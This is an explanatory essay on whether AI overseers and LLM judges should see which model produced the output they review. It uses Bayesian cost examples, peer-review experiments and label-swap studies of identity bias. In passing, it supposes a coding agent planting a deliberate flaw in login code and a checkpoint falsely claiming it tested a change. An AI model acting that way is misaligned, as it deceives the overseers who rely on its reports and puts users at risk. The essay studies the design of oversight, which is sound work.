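# Should AI overseers know which model produced the output they judge?

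## What it means to judge blind or with the source in view

In much of AI oversight, a person, another AI model or an automated pipeline checks an AI system's output and decides whether to use it. Whoever sets up the check also decides, sometimes without noticing, whether the checker knows which system produced the output. Hiding the source keeps the checker from favouring or distrusting an output because of the system's name, but showing it lets the checker take into account that system's past errors and lets someone trace repeated failures back to it. Scientific journals, forensic laboratories and courts have argued over the same choice for human work for much longer.

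Suppose a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own) proposes a change to the function that checks passwords on a website, and a reviewer must approve it or hold it. The code reads well and its tests pass. If the reviewer can see which model wrote the change, they may recall that colleagues had to undo that model's last three changes to login code. Otherwise, the reviewer has only the code, its tests and the description to go on.

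Often the reviewer is an AI system too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same software projects. Among the agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 57.63%, humans and agents together 34.29%, and humans alone 8.08%. These figures miss some human attention because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. Human reviewers seem to want to know where code came from. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-authored changes, and they valued clear statements of ownership and provenance. The survey relied on practitioners' own accounts of how they review.

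In 2019, Google tried hiding the names of human authors from code reviewers. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, describe a browser extension that removed the author's name from 5,217 reviews by 300 engineers and gave each reviewer a button to restore it. Only 47 reports in the logs show that a reviewer pressed the button. Some did so because they lacked context for the change, and others because they needed to know whether the author had permission to make it. For example, when a change added its author to a file's list of owners, the extension hid the name that needed approval. The low count somewhat overstates how well reviewers managed without knowing the author, because they correctly guessed who it was in about three quarters of ordinary reviews. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend keeping an emergency button and revealing the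 author immediately after the review.

### Terms

The reviewer in each of these cases is the *overseer*, meaning the person, AI model or pipeline that judges another system's output and decides what happens to it. The *source* is whatever produced the output. An overseer may be an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores, compares or approves outputs. In *blind judgment* the overseer has no information about the source, while in *source-aware judgment* it can see the source or its record.

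A *track record* is a count of a source's past successes and failures, each confirmed by something other than the judgment now being made. It includes changes that engineers later rolled back as faulty, but not a reviewer's hunch that the model writes sloppy code. Reviewers can use the record to estimate the *base rate*, or *prior*, which is the probability that an output from this source is defective, before anyone has examined it. Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated reviewer gives each of many changes a 20% chance of having a defect, about one in five of them will have one.

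Two further numbers describe how well an overseer tells defective changes from sound ones. If "defective" counts as the positive outcome, *sensitivity* is the share of defective changes that the overseer flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound changes that it lets through. If "sound" counts as positive, the two numbers swap, so readers need to know which outcome the tester counted as positive to interpret either one.

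*Identity bias* is a change in judgment that is caused by the source's name or role and not warranted by the source's actual error rate. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Prejudice, worse code or both could explain that gap. A *label-swap test* helps separate these explanations by showing a judge the same output under different source names and measuring how the verdict changes. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues found in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) that names do change LLM judges' verdicts, but calling a change unwarranted still requires comparing it with the real difference in error rates.

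An AI judge may also show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. This could already happen in ordinary software work, where an AI product sometimes reviews code changes it wrote itself. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) compares such cases with those in which one product reviewed another's changes.

### Levels of identity

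"Which model wrote this?" can have several correct answers. The source may be a developer such as OpenAI, a model family such as Claude, or a *checkpoint*, which is one saved version of a model. Further training produces a new checkpoint, which may behave differently. The source may also be one running agent, meaning a checkpoint together with its instructions, its tools and what it has done so far on the task. It can also be a role. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The same checkpoint may play both sides, in which case knowing its name doesn't help the judge tell which debater is right.

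A record kept at one of these levels can mislead at another. Suppose 38 of a family's 1,000 recorded changes were defective, or 3.8%. An older checkpoint may have written 900 of the changes, with 18 defects (2%), and the newest checkpoint the other 100, with 20 defects (20%). An overseer who applies the family's rate to the newest checkpoint understates its defect rate by a factor of more than five. At the finest level, records can be too short to rely on. The defect rate of an agent that started this morning mostly reflects luck.

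Research on agent-written code already runs into the problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) surveys studies of such code, many of which draw on a single dataset called AIDev. Some find that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than humans'. Others find higher acceptance for Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The direction depends on which agents, repositories and thresholds each study includes, so the bare label "AI-written" is a poor guide to how any one agent's work will fare. (Acceptance is also only the reviewers' verdict. It would not by itself make a track record in the sense above.)

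Respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* put more weight on the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent than on the usual cues of authorship. For some purposes, it may therefore be useful to treat the person and the model together as the source.

### Three places where identity can enter

The source's identity can affect an oversight process through what the judge sees, the rule that combines verdicts into a decision, and the records the system keeps. A designer can decide each of these separately.

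In the password example, the judge could be blind to the source even though other parts of the process use it. The judge might read the change without the model's name and report a 10% chance of a defect. A separate rule that uses the name could then require a second review of any login code from a checkpoint with a bad record on login code. The log would store the checkpoint's exact identifier with the verdict and, months later, with a record of whether the change broke anything.

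If the log also left out the name, nobody could build a track record, and if one change turned out to contain a deliberate flaw, nobody could find the other changes that the same checkpoint had written. If the judge sees the name but the decision rule officially ignores it, the name can still influence the outcome through the judge's impression, by an amount that nobody has chosen or can easily measure.

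Peer review has long split the work in a similar way, with referees who report on a paper and an editor who decides. The editor may know who wrote the paper when the referees don't. At the 2023 conference on Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, reviewers instead wrote their first reviews without authors' names, then saw the names and could revise. According to *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023), reviewers changed the overall score in 7.1% of reviews after seeing the names, and the changes had a very weak and statistically insignificant correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions.

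### Is a past error rate relevant to the task?

Ballantyne and Celniker (2024), in *No Peeking*, defend blinding as the default in scientific peer review. They count information as *task-relevant* if it is good evidence for answering the task's question accurately, and *task-irrelevant* if it is not. The same fact can therefore be irrelevant at one stage of a review and relevant at the next. In a tiered review, the referee first assesses a study's methods without seeing its results, because a welcome or unwelcome result could bias the assessment, and examines the results afterwards. *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, by the National Commission on Forensic Science, likewise holds that laboratory examiners should rely solely on task-relevant information.

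Ballantyne and Celniker derive from the definition a norm they call presumptive blinding: reviewers should not see task-irrelevant information unless hiding it has a significant downside. They count an author's track record as irrelevant because they think real reviewers can't use it to make better decisions. They accept that it could help in theory, for example if 95% of an author's past papers are good and a reviewer tells good papers from bad less reliably than that. But a reviewer may have an author's good record without knowing that it is good. Topic, technique and team all change between papers, and there is no obvious rule for weighting those changes. Researchers' standards also slip after promotion, and a list of publications leaves out unpublished failures.

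The definition carries over to AI, but the practical objections are somewhat weaker there. A fixed checkpoint is much closer to the widget machine than a scientist is, and an operator can log every output, including the rejected ones, so failures need not go missing from the record. But tasks change from week to week, and a developer may put a new checkpoint behind an old product name, leaving a record of a system that is no longer running. The claim that reviewers can never be in a position to rely on a record therefore looks too strong for models, though it is a fair warning about carelessly kept records.

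Even a reliable error rate for a source is awkward to use, because its relevance depends on what the judge is asked. If the question is whether the output meets a rubric (a list of scoring criteria), the error rate seems irrelevant, since code either rejects expired passwords or doesn't, whoever wrote it. But the error rate matters when the judge is asked whether to act on the output, because the judge may have missed a defect, and the chance that one remains depends partly on how often the source introduces them.

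Read strictly, the definition in *No Peeking* would let a judge who is unsure of the answer use a sound record on the rubric question too, because anything that makes one answer more probable is evidence for it. The judge should still leave the record out, because the verdict should reflect what inspection found. If the judge has already marked the change down for its author's history, a decision rule that then applies the same history counts it twice.

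### The work alone, or all the evidence

People who favour blind judging appeal first to impartiality, which Ballantyne and Celniker describe as treating like cases alike. An impartial reviewer can still be wrong, but they expect impartiality to improve accuracy over many cases by removing one kind of error. They point to a study of submissions to a conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. Reviewers who saw authors' names favoured senior coauthors and disfavoured Asian authors, and their reviews were no better than blind ones at predicting expert-rated quality, attendance at the talks or later publication. The study covers one conference in one field and concerns human authors, but it shows that extra information can change verdicts without improving them.

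The opposing view rests on the principle of total evidence. According to Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence*, the rational probability of a hypothesis H is P(H|E), its probability given all the available relevant evidence E. For the password change, H is "this change has a defect", and E includes the code, the test results and the record of the checkpoint that wrote it. On this view, a judge who discards the record ignores relevant evidence. Schurz bases his defence on a proof by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows, roughly, that someone who updates correctly cannot expect to make worse decisions by looking at additional free evidence.

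Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, models what an editor might gain from knowing a paper's author. A referee gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the paper's quality. The editor combines it with a prior expectation and publishes the paper if the result clears a threshold. Her prior is the author's own average quality if she knows the author, and the average of the whole field if she doesn't. Because her prior is more informative for authors she knows, the papers she accepts from them are better on average than those she accepts from strangers, even though the authors she knows are no better as a group. The gain disappears if the referee's report is perfect or if authors do not differ in average quality.

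Heesen argues that knowing the author doesn't help in mathematics either, because a competent reader can check the argument on the page. Readers of a laboratory paper, however, have to trust that the experiment went as described. Agent-written code can resemble either case. A reviewer can rerun a test suite but has to take the agent's word that it tried the change on a live server. Heesen also argues that judging a paper by the average quality of its author's work is unfair, because two equally good papers then have different chances. It is doubtful that a checkpoint can be treated unfairly, but its developer and the person who prompted it have a clearer complaint.

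Part of the disagreement is about how evaluators use names. According to *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (Uchida, 2025), hiding names can improve the selection if evaluators use them to act on a prejudice, but can make it worse if evaluators use them as informative signals of quality.

Courts recognise that people can also give relevant information too much weight. American prosecutors may not open their case with a defendant's earlier crimes. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Michelson v. United States* (1948) that the law excludes such a history, although it is relevant, for fear that it will "weigh too much with the jury". Good's proof does not cover this case, because it assumes someone who updates correctly. A formula in the decision rule might update correctly where a human or AI judge does not.

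Better evidence about the work can also make the source matter less. Schurz describes facts about a person's group as "screened off" when more specific evidence is available, meaning that the group facts no longer change the probability. A reviewer who has only skimmed the code for the password function might learn a lot about its correctness from the name of the model that wrote it, but a reviewer with a machine-checked proof that the function meets every requirement would learn nothing more.

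## Working out what knowing the source is worth

Most reviews fall somewhere between a quick skim of the code and a machine-checked proof. In these cases, a designer can calculate how much knowing the source helps by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The calculation takes a few numbers about the judge, the sources and how bad mistakes would be.

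### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a defect are the probability that an output is defective divided by the probability that it is good, so a 20% chance of a defect is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The overseer starts from the odds given by the source's base rate and multiplies them by a number called the *likelihood ratio*:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

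The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a verdict points towards a defect. For a flag, it is the share of defective outputs that the judge flags divided by the share of good outputs that it flags. If "defective" counts as the positive outcome, this is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. A judge that flags good and defective outputs equally often has a ratio of 1, so its flags don't change the odds that an output is defective.

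If the judge is equally good at spotting defects in output from every source, the source affects only the starting odds. Everything the judge learns from inspecting the output goes into the ratio.

### Two sources and one judge

The numbers in this example are invented. Source A and source B each supply 500 outputs. Defects appear in 2% of A's outputs and 20% of B's. An LLM judge examines all 1,000 without knowing which source produced each one. It flags 80% of the defective outputs and 10% of the good ones, so a defective output is 8 times as likely to be flagged as a good one (a likelihood ratio of 8).

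An output from A starts with odds of 10 to 490, or 1 to 49. A flag raises them to 8 to 49, which is a probability of 14%. An output from B starts at 1 to 4, and a flag raises it to 8 to 4, or 67%. An overseer who doesn't know the source has to start from the pooled rate of 110 defects in 1,000 outputs. Those odds are 11 to 89, and a flag raises them to 88 to 89, or about 50%. Counting the outputs gives the same answers:

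| | Source A | Source B | Source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Defective outputs flagged | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| Good outputs | 490 | 400 | 890 |
| Good outputs flagged | 49 | 40 | 89 |
| Chance that a flagged output is defective | 14% | 67% | 50% |
| Chance that an unflagged output is defective | 0.5% | 5% | 3% |

The judge examines both sources' work equally well, but A makes so few mistakes that most flags on its outputs are false alarms.

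Whether a 14% chance of a defect justifies blocking an output depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that missing a defect wastes 7 hours of an engineer's time and blocking a good output wastes 3. If the probability of a defect is p, letting the output through wastes 7p hours on average and blocking it wastes 3(1 − p). Blocking therefore wastes less time on average when p is above 30%.

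A blind overseer therefore blocks every flagged output, because the 50% chance that one is defective is above the 30% threshold for blocking. This misses 22 defects and blocks 89 good outputs, for a total cost of 22 × 7 + 89 × 3 = 421. An overseer who knows the source and has the correct base rates blocks B's flagged outputs but lets A's through. The cost is 70 for A's outputs (10 missed defects) and 260 for B's (20 missed defects and 40 good outputs blocked), for a total of 330, which is about a fifth lower.

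All of that saving comes from ignoring the judge's flags on A's work. The source-aware overseer accepts 49 good outputs that the judge wrongly flagged, but it also lets through 8 more defects, raising the number missed from 22 to 30. That is the right trade at these costs, but it may surprise someone who expected source information to make the check stricter.

Knowing the source would make a difference at other costs. If a missed defect cost 100, blocking would be worthwhile for any output with more than about a 3% chance of being defective. The overseer would then block A's flagged outputs after all. It would also block all of B's outputs, even the ones the judge had passed, because 5% of those are defective. Knowing the source would cut the total cost from 2,467 to 1,547.

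### When the name changes no decision

Running the calculation backwards shows which sources are worth identifying. With the original costs, the 30% threshold equals odds of 3 to 7. A flag multiplies the odds of a defect by 8, so it justifies a block for any source whose starting odds are above 3 to 56, or a base rate of about 5%. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 20/90, because the judge leaves 20% of defective outputs and 90% of good ones unflagged. The overseer should therefore let unflagged outputs through unless the source's base rate is above about 66%.

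The overseer should follow the judge's verdict for any source with a defect rate between 5% and 66%. B's rate of 20% is within this range but A's rate of 2% is below it, so knowing the source changes only what happens to A's outputs. If A's rate were 6%, knowing the source would save nothing, even though B would still produce more than three times as many defects.

A more accurate judge widens the range. Suppose the judge is 99% accurate on both defective and good outputs, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 99. The probability that a flagged output is defective is then 67% if it came from A, 96% if it came from B and 92% if the source is unknown. All three are well above 30%, and the probabilities for unflagged outputs are all below 1%. The overseer therefore makes the same decisions whether or not it knows the source, and its total loss is about 34. A wrong record of the source would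 do no harm here either, because the decisions don't depend on it.

So the overseer doesn't need a precise error rate. If its record lists A's rate as 1% when the true rate is 4%, it makes the same decisions as it would with the correct figure, because both are below the 5% limit. Mistakes about a source whose true rate is very close to the limit don't matter much either, because blocking its flagged outputs is about as good as letting them through.

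The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the judge spots both sources' defects equally well. A may have a low error rate because it avoids obvious mistakes, so the ones it does make could be harder to see. If the judge caught only 40% of A's defects, the likelihood ratio of a flag on A's work would be 4 and the chance of a defect after a flag would be about 8%. Testing the judge on both sources' outputs together would hide this, so it seems better to measure its accuracy separately for each source wherever there are enough confirmed defects.

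### When the record is wrong

Suppose the overseer swaps the two base rates, perhaps because the record belongs to an older checkpoint or a reviewer is going by reputation. The overseer blocks A's flagged outputs, for a loss of 161, and lets through everything from B, including all 100 defects, for a loss of 700. The total is 861, more than twice the loss from judging without knowing the source.

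Compared with blind judgment, which has an expected loss of 421, using the correct base rates lowers the loss by 91 to 330, and swapping them between the two models raises it by 440 to 861. If the overseer ranks the models correctly with probability q, the expected loss is 330q + 861(1 − q), which is below 421 only when q is above about 83%. An overseer who can pick the more reliable model 80% of the time, and who treats each pick as certain, would therefore do better not knowing which model produced the output.

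The 83% break-even point depends on the costs. When a missed defect costs 100, swapping the base rates brings the total cost to 3,590, and source-aware judgment costs less on average if the order is right more than about 55% of the time. Designers should calculate the break-even point from their own numbers.

This doesn't contradict Good's proof about free evidence, because the overseer in the example updates incorrectly by treating a doubtful record as certain. Suppose they instead account for the order being right only 80% of the time. The source that looks better then has a base rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%. That is above the 5% limit, so the overseer blocks flagged outputs from both sources, as a blind overseer would, and the expected loss is 421. If the order is right 90% of the time, the base rate is 3.8%, the overseer lets A's flagged outputs through, and the expected loss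 falls to about 383.

Knowing the source is worth most when the judge is weak, the sources differ widely and their records are accurate. A strong judge doesn't need to know the source, and an overseer has no reason to treat similar sources differently. The example takes the base rates as given, although estimating them is substantial work, and it assumes that the sources don't change their behaviour in response to their records.

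### What names did for peer reviewers

Source information seems promising for scientific peer review, because reviewers are fairly weak judges. The most detailed evidence comes from *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025), a field experiment at a computational neuroscience conference. When two reviewers with the same access to authors' names scored the same submission, their scores correlated at only about 0.25.

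The experiment covered all 657 submissions to the 2020 conference. Uchida randomly chose which of the 245 reviewers would see authors' names, and each submission went to two blind and two non-blind reviewers. They scored it from 1 to 10 based only on a short description and a two-page summary. Five years later, Uchida looked up how often each paper had been cited and whether a journal had published it.

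Blind and non-blind scores predicted citations equally well. In both groups, a paper that ranked 10 percentile points higher in the reviewers' scores ranked about 2.6 points higher in citations on average. When the outcome was publication, weighted by the journal's standing, the increase was 2.2 points for blind scores and 1.8 for non-blind ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Papers chosen by blind scores alone would have been about as good as papers chosen by non-blind scores alone. Uchida could generally rule out a loss of more than 5 citations per paper from blinding. That is small compared with the spread between papers, but the average paper had only about 26 citations, so showing reviewers the names could still have a modest benefit.

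Citations could also be a circular measure if papers were cited more because the conference had accepted them. Uchida compared papers just above and just below the acceptance threshold and found no significant effect of acceptance on later citations or publication.

Seeing applicants' names did affect who got in. Non-blind reviewers scored students' papers about half a point lower than other applicants' papers, and blinding reduced that gap by more than 60%. Using only non-blind scores, the conference would have accepted students 12 percentage points less often than otherwise similar non-students, but with only blind scores the difference would have almost disappeared.

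The names didn't help, partly because the summaries already showed much of what a name could reveal. On its own, an applicant's institution looks like a useful base rate, since papers by applicants from institutions outside the top 20 received about 12 fewer citations on average. Among papers whose content blind reviewers would rate equally, the gap shrank to about 2 citations and was no longer statistically significant. This is close to what Schurz calls screening off.

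Uchida's comparison corrects for noise in individual scores, so it uses the average rating that blind reviewers would give the content. A single reviewer is less accurate than that average and could in principle still gain from knowing the institution. But the non-blind reviewers, who could often have inferred the institution from the names they saw, predicted no better than the blind ones.

Reviewers may also have held wrong beliefs about some authors. In a second experiment at the same conference in 2024, Uchida asked reviewers to forecast how submissions would do. Reviewers expected students' papers to receive about 5 fewer citations than non-students' papers of comparable content. Among the earlier submissions, the actual difference was about half a citation, and students' papers were 8 percentage points more likely to be published. This resembles the overseer with a wrong record, but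 the evidence is only suggestive, because the forecasts and outcomes concern different years' submissions and the gap between forecast and actual citations was not statistically significant.

According to Uchida's model of the scores, reviewers marked students down mostly because they expected students to give less engaging talks. If that estimate is right, the name affected the scores mostly through a consideration outside the organisers' criteria, which were significance, originality, clarity and relevance.

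The results for gender show a different risk, which is that the track record may itself be biased. Papers by female applicants received about 11 fewer citations than papers by male applicants with comparable content. The difference was statistically significant, but reviewers' forecasts barely reflected it. An overseer who used citations as the track record would therefore rate women's papers lower, and might even predict citations better by doing so. But as Uchida notes, the people who cite papers may be biased too, in which case a reviewer who relied on citations would adopt their bias. A model's record can be biased in the same way if it counts rejections by reviewers who could see the model's name.

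Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, studied 530 submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making. Ballantyne and Celniker cite this experiment in favour of blinding. The researchers recruited more than 100 reviewers and randomly assigned half of them to see the authors' names, according to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher. Each submission received at least three blinded and three unblinded reviews.

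The two sets of reviewers agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions. The names can't explain all of the disagreement, because two blind panels would disagree too. Pleskac told INFORMS that variability between reviewers was "by far the strongest effect", whether or not they knew the authors. In Uchida's data, switching from non-blind to blind scores would have displaced 30% of the accepted papers. As a rough estimate, Uchida attributes about 25 of those 30 percentage points to the quirks of the reviewers each paper happened to get.

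The evidence that names did not improve prediction is stronger for later publication than for talks. Both kinds of rating predicted publication across all 530 submissions. Neither predicted how the talks went, but the researchers could test that only on submissions accepted as talks. This excluded the weaker submissions, which would have made any rating's predictive value harder to detect. Pleskac and colleagues conclude that including authors' identities does not improve reliability or validity enough to justify the risk of favouring particular people or groups.

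### From human reviewers to AI overseers

These results are a reason to be sceptical of showing an AI overseer only a model's name, but they don't show that a well-kept record of the model's error rate would be useless.

The main difference is that the reviewers in Uchida's experiment saw names without affiliations and had to work out for themselves what each name implied. The closest AI equivalent is to tell an LLM judge which model wrote an output and leave it to rely on whatever its training data contained about that model. In the A and B example, a formula instead applies a measured rate after the judge has reported its verdict, and neither experiment tested that.

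Rates should also be easier to measure for models than for scientists. Conference reviewers see one or a few papers from each of hundreds of authors, while a company may run a handful of checkpoints that each produce thousands of outputs. For many of those outputs, someone can later determine whether they were defective, which is a clearer outcome than a citation count.

The finding about institutions probably carries over when a source's weaknesses show in its work. If a weak model writes visibly worse code, a blind judge will already mark the code down, and knowing the model's name will add little. The finding carries over less well when inspection reveals almost nothing, as with an agent's claim to have tried a change on a live server. Knowing that the same checkpoint has made false reports before could then give the judge evidence that isn't in the text.

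Instead of revealing the source, an operator can add another AI judge, which is much easier than finding another expert for a conference. Suppose the operator in the example adds a second judge that is as accurate as the first and makes errors independently, and blocks only the outputs that both judges flag. With the source hidden, the expected cost is about 304, compared with 330 for one judge that knows the base rates perfectly. This ignores the cost of running the second judge, and independence is a strong assumption. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss many of the same defects, in which case the second adds much less.

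The peer-review experiments measured the average quality of papers or how many were published. An overseer of AI systems may care more about a rare output that does serious damage, such as login code with a deliberate flaw. Two review arrangements could select equally good work on average but differ in how often they let such an output through, and experiments with 530 or 657 ordinary submissions could not have detected that difference.

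## Testing whether a judge misuses the source's name

An LLM judge is easier to test for identity bias than a human reviewer. A person who has read a piece of code remembers it, so a tester can't learn how they would have judged it under a different name. An LLM judge can start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so a tester can show it the same output repeatedly and change only the name.

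### Running a label-swap test

Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to review code from several models and wants to know whether the judge can safely see their names. A label-swap test takes five steps:

1. Collect outputs whose quality the company already knows, such as code with a set of tests that the judge doesn't see. Include good and defective outputs.
2. Show each output to the judge with no name, with the true name, with the names of other models and with an invented name. Use a new conversation each time and keep the rest of the prompt identical.
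3. Repeat some of these runs without changing anything, to see how often the judge's verdict varies by itself.
4. Record both the judge's score and its decision, and compare them across names for each output.
5. Compare the changes with what the models' real error rates would justify.

The invented name matters because some judges react to any name. Suppose a judge approves 60% of changes that have no name attached, 68% of the same changes under an invented name and 70% under model A's name. Of the 10 percentage points that A's name adds, 8 come from the presence of a name and only 2 from its being A's. Without the invented name, all 10 would seem to come from A's reputation.

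A test should measure both scores and decisions, because the size of a score change doesn't show whether the decision changed. If the judge approves anything that scores 7 or more, a name that lowers a score from 7.1 to 6.9 changes the decision, while one that lowers it from 9.5 to 8 doesn't. Changes can also cancel out in an average. If, out of 100 decisions, a name turns 10 approvals into rejections and 10 rejections into approvals, the approval rate stays the same even though the name changed 20 of them.

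A small test can greatly underestimate how often a judge's decisions change. If 5 of 100 decisions change, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If none of 60 change, the true rate could still be nearly 5%.

### How large a change the error rates would justify

In the earlier example, 2% of source A's outputs and 20% of source B's were defective. A flagged output had a 14% chance of being defective if it came from A and a 67% chance if it came from B. Suppose the judge has to estimate this chance, and a tester relabels one of A's flagged outputs as B's. The judge cannot detect that the label is false, so it should raise its estimate by 53 percentage points, from 14% to 67%.

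The same check works for other outputs if we use odds. The starting odds of a defect are 1:49 for A and 1:4 for B, so replacing A's name with B's should multiply the judge's odds by about 12, regardless of how it rates the code. If its estimate jumps from 10% to 90%, its odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. This is more than six times the justified factor, and the excess is identity bias. If the estimate only rises from 14% to 20%, the judge is making too little use of the source, which wastes information but isn't identity bias.

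The factor of 12 is based on the assumption that the judge detects both sources' defects equally well. A tester with enough data can avoid that assumption by grouping outputs according to the judge's blind verdict and comparing how many of A's and B's outputs in each group were really defective. Uchida compared institutions in much the same way.

The justified change also depends on the judge's task. If it's scoring code against a rubric, no change is justified. If it's deciding whether to block an output at the earlier 30% threshold, relabelling A's output as B's should change the decision on a flagged output but not on an unflagged one.

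Most published label-swap experiments don't include this comparison with real error rates. The omission matters little when judges rate only the content, because any shift caused by the name is then unjustified. When judges decide how far to trust an output or whether to use it, some of the shift may be justified, so the experiments show that names affect judgments but not how much of the effect is bias.

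### Swapping one model's name for another's

Saraf and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to write a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. They picked the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

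Gemini's judgments of its own posts show the effect most clearly. It picked them as the best 45% of the time when no post had a label, 11% when they carried Gemini's name and 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude picked its own posts 18% of the time, rather than 60%, when they carried Gemini's name. Saraf and colleagues report swings of up to 50 percentage points in these preference shares, although the largest they give figures for are closer to 40. The quality ratings never moved by more than 12 points.

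Part of the difference between 50 and 12 probably comes from the measures themselves. Only one post can be the best, so if three posts are about equally good, a slight change in how the judge sees them can change the winner. The false labels also changed all three names at once, so a post could lose votes because its own label got worse or because a rival's got better, and we can't tell which from the preference shares. A company should therefore expect names to distort an LLM judge's results more when the judge chooses between models than when it grades outputs individually.

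The experiment is small, with ten titles and no reported confidence intervals. It didn't include an invented name, so it can't show how the judges would have reacted to an unfamiliar label. No one independently established which posts were best, though that matters less here because the judges were comparing the posts themselves.

In a small experiment from September 2026, three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) reviewed 63 short Python programs, each in a correct version and a version with one bug. For each version, the model chose either MERGE, which accepts the code as it stands, or TEST. Testing took 3 minutes, and merging a bug lost 2 hours. The experimenter changed only the name of the coding agent that had supposedly submitted the program, and some of the names were invented.

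Names typically changed the probability of choosing MERGE by between 0.03 and 0.19. For one reviewer, Qwen3.6-27B, the name Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 0.19, but invented names raised it by 0.08 on average, which leaves about 0.11 for Claude's reputation. Another reviewer, gpt-oss-120b, became more cautious whatever name it saw and was harshest on code attributed to "an external assistant", which has no reputation. When it saw the names of Google's Gemma models, it switched from MERGE to TEST in 34 of 126 decisions.

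The effects also depended on the language of the instructions. Invented names made Qwen more likely to merge when the instructions were in English and slightly less likely when they were in Polish or Chinese, although the code and the name stayed the same. Passing a test in English therefore doesn't show that a judge will treat names properly in another language.

Each reviewer ranked the names in a stable order, but no two orders reliably agreed, and some were close to opposite. This suggests that the reviewers had not absorbed a common view of which models write good code. Two opposite rankings can't both be a good guide to the models' real error rates, so at least some of these reviewers had poor priors.

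The costs in this experiment make it hard to say how much of the change was unjustified. Merging is worthwhile only if the chance of a bug is below 2.5%, so a modest difference between two agents' real error rates could be a good reason to test one agent's code and merge the other's. The experimenter didn't measure those rates, and a single model had written all the code. The reviewers also answered without first reasoning step by step, whereas larger judges would often reason that way in practice.

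### Human and AI labels

More research has tested the labels "human" and "AI" than the names of particular models. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 150 health questions, each with one answer from a human professional and one from GPT-4o. The researchers labelled each answer "human" or "AI", either correctly or incorrectly, and asked 40 people and eight LLM judges how much they trusted the answers on a five-point scale. Each person read 12 answers and never saw the same answer under both labels.

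People gave answers labeled as human-written an average rating of 3.80 and answers labeled as AI-written 3.67. All eight LLM judges also favored the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. But when Sun and colleagues compared the answers by their true author, people gave GPT-4o's answers 3.85 and the professionals' answers 3.62, and the LLM judges also preferred GPT-4o's. Both groups therefore marked answers down for an AI label even though they rated the AI's answers higher.

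If those ratings track quality, the label pushed trust in the wrong direction, and the whole effect was identity bias. But the ratings may not track quality, because the participants had no medical background and LLM judges may just favor the way LLMs write.

Sun and colleagues also used a placebo label, which replaced "human" or "AI" with the meaningless word "TAG". They measured the judge models' uncertainty by how evenly the models spread their probability over the five possible ratings. The models were most uncertain under the AI label and about equally certain under the human and placebo labels. The meaning of the AI label seems to have caused the extra uncertainty, because the placebo took up the same space in the prompt without having that effect.

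Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, got a different result for LLM judges. They showed 505 people sound comments and comments with logical fallacies, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw one of four authorship labels or none, and rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels.

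People gave fallacious comments an average rating of 3.35 when they believed a human had written them, compared with 2.53 under an AI label and 2.40 with no label. The label made little difference to ratings of sound comments. A label-swap test therefore needs defective outputs as well as good ones, because good outputs alone would have missed the effect.

The three LLM judges hardly reacted to the labels. The labels had a small overall effect, but no two differed significantly once Nahar and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

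Both studies included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of models alone doesn't explain the disagreement. A likelier explanation is that the studies asked different questions. Whether an argument contains a fallacy depends only on the text, but it's natural to consider who wrote a health answer when deciding how far to trust it. This is a guess, because the studies also differ in subject and in how they presented the labels. If it's right, judges misuse names less when the question is narrow and they can answer it from the output, and a company has to run the test with the prompt it will really use.

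### When the judge rates the author's position

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral wrote 4,800 statements on 24 controversial topics. The same four models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. Each condition either gave no author or attributed the statement to "a person", a person from one of three countries, "an LLM" or one of the four models by name.

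Telling the judges that an LLM had written a statement changed their average agreement by less than 1 point out of 100. Attributing statements to "a person from China" had a much larger effect. DeepSeek's average agreement fell by about 6 points across all topics and by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese sovereignty fell from 85 to 0 when the stated author changed from "a person" to "a person from China".

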